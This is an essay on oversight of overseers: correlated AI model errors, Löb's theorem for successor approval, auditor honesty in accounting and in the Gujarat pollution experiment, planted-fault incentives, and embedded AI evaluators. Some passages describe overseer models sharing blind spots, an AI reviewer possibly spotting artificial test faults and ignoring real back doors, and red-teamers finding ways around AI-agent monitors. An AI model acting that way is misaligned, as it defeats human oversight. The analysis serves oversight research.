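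*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with one level that the others can't change. A company's managers can revise their plans and their measures of success, but the company will still go bankrupt if it loses too much money. Bankruptcy is a slow, crude test, but it doesn't depend on the managers' judgement. It works because other companies survive to learn from the failure, so it is a poor model for errors that nobody could recover from.

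### Mistakes that overseers share

Copies of one model share its blind spots, so they can correct little in one another. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they too may overlook the same faults, even without colluding.

Goel and colleagues measured this. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

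similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, they agree on 9 percentage points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so a simple version of the measure puts their similarity at 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

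The researchers compared the mistakes of 130 models, each against models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the study doesn't establish why the trend exists. If the trend continues, independent overseers will become harder to find as people come to depend on them.

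Nine model judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

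A small overlap in the faults that overseers miss can undo much of the benefit of adding more overseers. Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of faults are invisible to all of them, at least one in 20 gets through, however many overseers with the same blind spot are added. Their unanimous approval would then look like stronger evidence than it is.

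Differences between models are also useful for training. In the experiment with larger and smaller models, the larger ones gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed most from their supervisors'.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A chain of overseers could try to avoid error altogether by relying on mathematical proof. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits this. Take any consistent formal system *T* that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and any statement *P*. Löb's theorem says:

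if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

*T* can therefore prove "if *T* proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If *T* could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1. By the theorem, *T* could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

An AI system that acts only when it can prove an action is safe cannot approve, in general, a successor that uses the same rules of proof. To do so, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, and Löb's theorem forbids that blanket endorsement. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before, while nested oversight needs each to prove more. Overseers that accept probable safety avoid the theorem, but the odds at each step must again be multiplied together.

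Complete trust in a successor causes its own problem, the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to an identical successor. If it is certain that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no reason to press it today. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, so nobody ever presses the button. Similarly, overseers might never test the program that the user can't read if each one approved it expecting a more capable one to test it later. A deadline solves the problem, because the last overseer before it has nobody to defer to and must run the test.

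## Auditing the auditors

Human auditors also have reasons to skip tests. Researchers have measured how often some of them filed false reports and what made them more honest.

### When accounting firms reviewed one another

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm check their books. Before 2002, the large accounting firms also tested each other's quality controls every three years, which was called peer review. The programme began in 1977, according to the Public Oversight Board (2002), the private body that supervised it.

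Arthur Andersen passed one of these reviews just before it collapsed. Andersen audited Enron, an energy trader that overstated its earnings and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The next month, the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reported that a rival, Deloitte & Touche, had examined 240 of Andersen's audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. This time Deloitte made extra checks because of Enron, and the oversight board sent three or four of its own auditors to watch, so Andersen passed despite two layers of checking above its own.

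Deloitte did find faults, including poor documentation of some procedures and problems in Andersen's communications with its clients' audit committees, but its overall verdict was clean (Accountancy Age, *Andersen audits slated by DTT*, 2002). Clean verdicts despite known faults may have been common. CNN (2002) relayed a Wall Street Journal story about a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, who had found major mistakes in peer reviews of the five largest firms and complained that the final assessments often ignored them.

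Peer review was circular because the reviewers were firms whose own work was in question. A firm that failed a rival could also expect a harsher review next time. In reviewing Andersen, Deloitte mainly tested whether the firm had sound procedures, not whether its clients' accounts were true. Andersen had stopped auditing public companies by the end of August 2002, after a conviction for obstructing justice that the Supreme Court later overturned.

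### The board that took over

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates firms and fines them. Its own inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Public companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so it can't win business by being lenient.

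However, the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had spoken in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect accounting firms on their territory, so researchers could compare firms that were open to inspection with firms that weren't. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing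 to report bad news.

Inspections also gave firms a new reason to cheat. Random inspections deter bad work only if firms don't know in advance which audits will be chosen. Senior staff at KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and employees revised the paperwork for some of them beforehand. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams.

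### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, in which an auditor visits three times and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

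The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
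- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning that this might happen.

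| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that by roughly 80%. The pattern was clearest for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors working for the plants put only 7% of dust readings above the limit, while the colleges put 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the plants' auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor who hasn't measured anything has reason to report a figure just under the limit, because it is legal without looking suspiciously good.

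Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

#### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution again. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the effect came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

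The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from accurate reports than plants slightly over the limit did.

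#### How much the re-checks achieved

Duflo and colleagues introduced three of the four parts together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the re-checks. Weaker evidence suggests that the re-checks mattered. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on agreement with the colleges. There was also tentative evidence that after a recent re-check of one of their clients, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system. They may have realised that the colleges could re-check those plants too.

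The re-checks would probably not have worked without the other parts. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. The other parts also needed the re-checks, since a randomly assigned auditor could otherwise have collected the higher fee, skipped the measurements and perhaps taken a bribe as well. Under the re-checks, an auditor who fell from the most accurate group to the least accurate lost 17,500 rupees per plant, more than the price of a cheap report under the old system.

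Nobody re-checked the colleges. Their measurements were a reasonable source of ground truth because they audited a different class of plants and had no commercial reason to please the plants in the study. But Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits might shrink over time if the colleges began colluding with auditors, and two years may be too short for such collusion to develop.

In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors, and it introduced these changes in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits whom.

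### A monitor who never finds anything

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed ending the regress of guardians by having them monitor one another in a circle. B monitors A, C monitors how well B monitors A, and A monitors C. This requires only three people, but if all three agree to ignore misconduct, nobody else is there to detect it. American accounting firms had much the same problem.

Monitoring can also fail in a straight chain. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers guardians who have no ethical motives, where any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. Monitoring then fails unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. In the earlier bribery example, each additional auditor likewise required a penalty ten times as large. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem, at least for two years, perhaps because surprise visits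 left little opportunity for a deal, or because some of the people involved were honest.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a way to motivate a monitor without adding another one. If a company pays a reviewer for every fault found in its programs, and the reviews frighten programmers into behaving, the reviewer finds no faults, earns nothing and stops looking. A flat salary gives the reviewer no reason to look at all. Rahman's solution is for the employer to secretly ask a worker to misbehave now and then, and to pay the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell requested misbehavior from the real kind, and so has to look for both.

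The employer already knows the right answer in the cases it has arranged, so those cases are an easy source of ground truth. Rahman's earlier conference paper, *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2009), concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

Let *s* be the fraction of programs with a planted fault, *c* the chance that a careful review finds it, *R* the reward and *k* the cost of the review to the reviewer. Careful work pays if

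*scR* > *k*.

If the employer plants faults in 1% of programs, and a review costs $5 and has an 80% chance of finding a planted fault, the reward must exceed $625. If the employer plants faults in only 0.1% of programs, the reward must exceed $6,250. By offering larger rewards, the employer can make planted faults as rare as it likes, but can't eliminate them. Economists call this virtual enforcement, because the workers behave as the employer wants almost all the time.

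The reviewer could also collect every reward by calling every program faulty. At $1,000 per planted fault, that would earn $10 per program without any work, while a careful review would earn $3 after costs. The employer therefore has to penalise false alarms, which means examining the programs that the reviewer flags.

#### Forced errors in TrueBit

Like random arbitration of market rulings, TrueBit uses a rare event with a large payout to keep people honest in the cases that nobody examines. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed it in 2017 for computations that are too expensive to run on a blockchain. A participant called a solver posts an answer, and others can recompute it and challenge any mistake. If solvers are always right, the challengers spend money on computing and earn nothing, so they leave, and solvers can then cheat safely. TrueBit therefore occasionally forces a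 solver to post a wrong answer, without penalty, and pays a large jackpot for catching it.

The scheme depends on secrecy. A solver who knows that an error is forced could tip off an accomplice, who would collect the jackpot without computing anything. Rahman's contract has the same weakness, because the worker could tell the monitor about the employer's request.

#### What planted errors miss

Planted faults also help to estimate how many real ones get through. Suppose a company hides 50 faults in its programs, and the reviewer finds 40 of them along with 8 real faults. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 10 real faults, and the reviewer missed 2. If the reviewer is only half as good at finding real ones, there were about 20, and the reviewer missed 12. The company can't tell from the planted faults which estimate is right, because the reviewer finds 40 of them in both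 cases. It also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody there has thought of.

A reviewer can also find every planted fault and still take bribes to ignore real ones. A programmer who has written a back door only has to tell the reviewer where it is. The reviewer then knows that the employer didn't plant it, and so loses no reward by keeping quiet. An AI reviewer might not need to be told, if planted faults look artificial enough for it to recognise them.

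Duflo and colleagues regard their re-checks as a good substitute for Rahman's planted deviations, because pollution already varies unpredictably without anyone asking a factory to discharge extra waste. Re-measuring could reveal any auditors' errors that the instruments could detect, including unanticipated ones, but it works only for quantities that a second team can measure.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

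In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outsiders will therefore examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

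Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, just as the plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

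METR has more financial freedom than an auditor who depends on one client's fees. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. METR (2026) also publicly criticised Anthropic in May, finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. That verdict was much tougher than the one Deloitte gave Andersen, though METR delivered it before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

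#### What readers are allowed to see

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in that report, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

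METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

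A second team with the same access could repeat a random sample of METR's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, so it would have existing relationships to build on. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. But each additional team adds to the risk that secrets leak. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

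#### What there is to measure

Repeating the work would help less with AI audits than it did in Gujarat, where the law limited dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre and the colleges had instruments to measure it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Companies seldom make claims about risk precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Two teams of evaluators could therefore agree only because they used the same poor test.

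Evaluators can be more certain of their findings when they test a company's monitoring systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees had carried out a similar test at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. As with planted errors, a tester who gets something past a monitor knows that the monitor missed it. The limits are also the same, since an AI agent might try something that a person didn't think of in three weeks.

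OpenAI agreed in November to admit embedded assessors from four organisations, including METR. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has its own agreed scope, so they won't necessarily check each other's work.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year. This removes one of Gyges's objections, because a company can't cancel an audit required by law. But a legal requirement isn't enough to make auditors honest. Gujarat's plants also had to submit audits by law, and their auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as within legal limits. Random assignment and payment from a common pool could help in Illinois too, but they require a supply of competent auditors with no stake in the result. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first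 year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and several already work for the companies they would have to audit.
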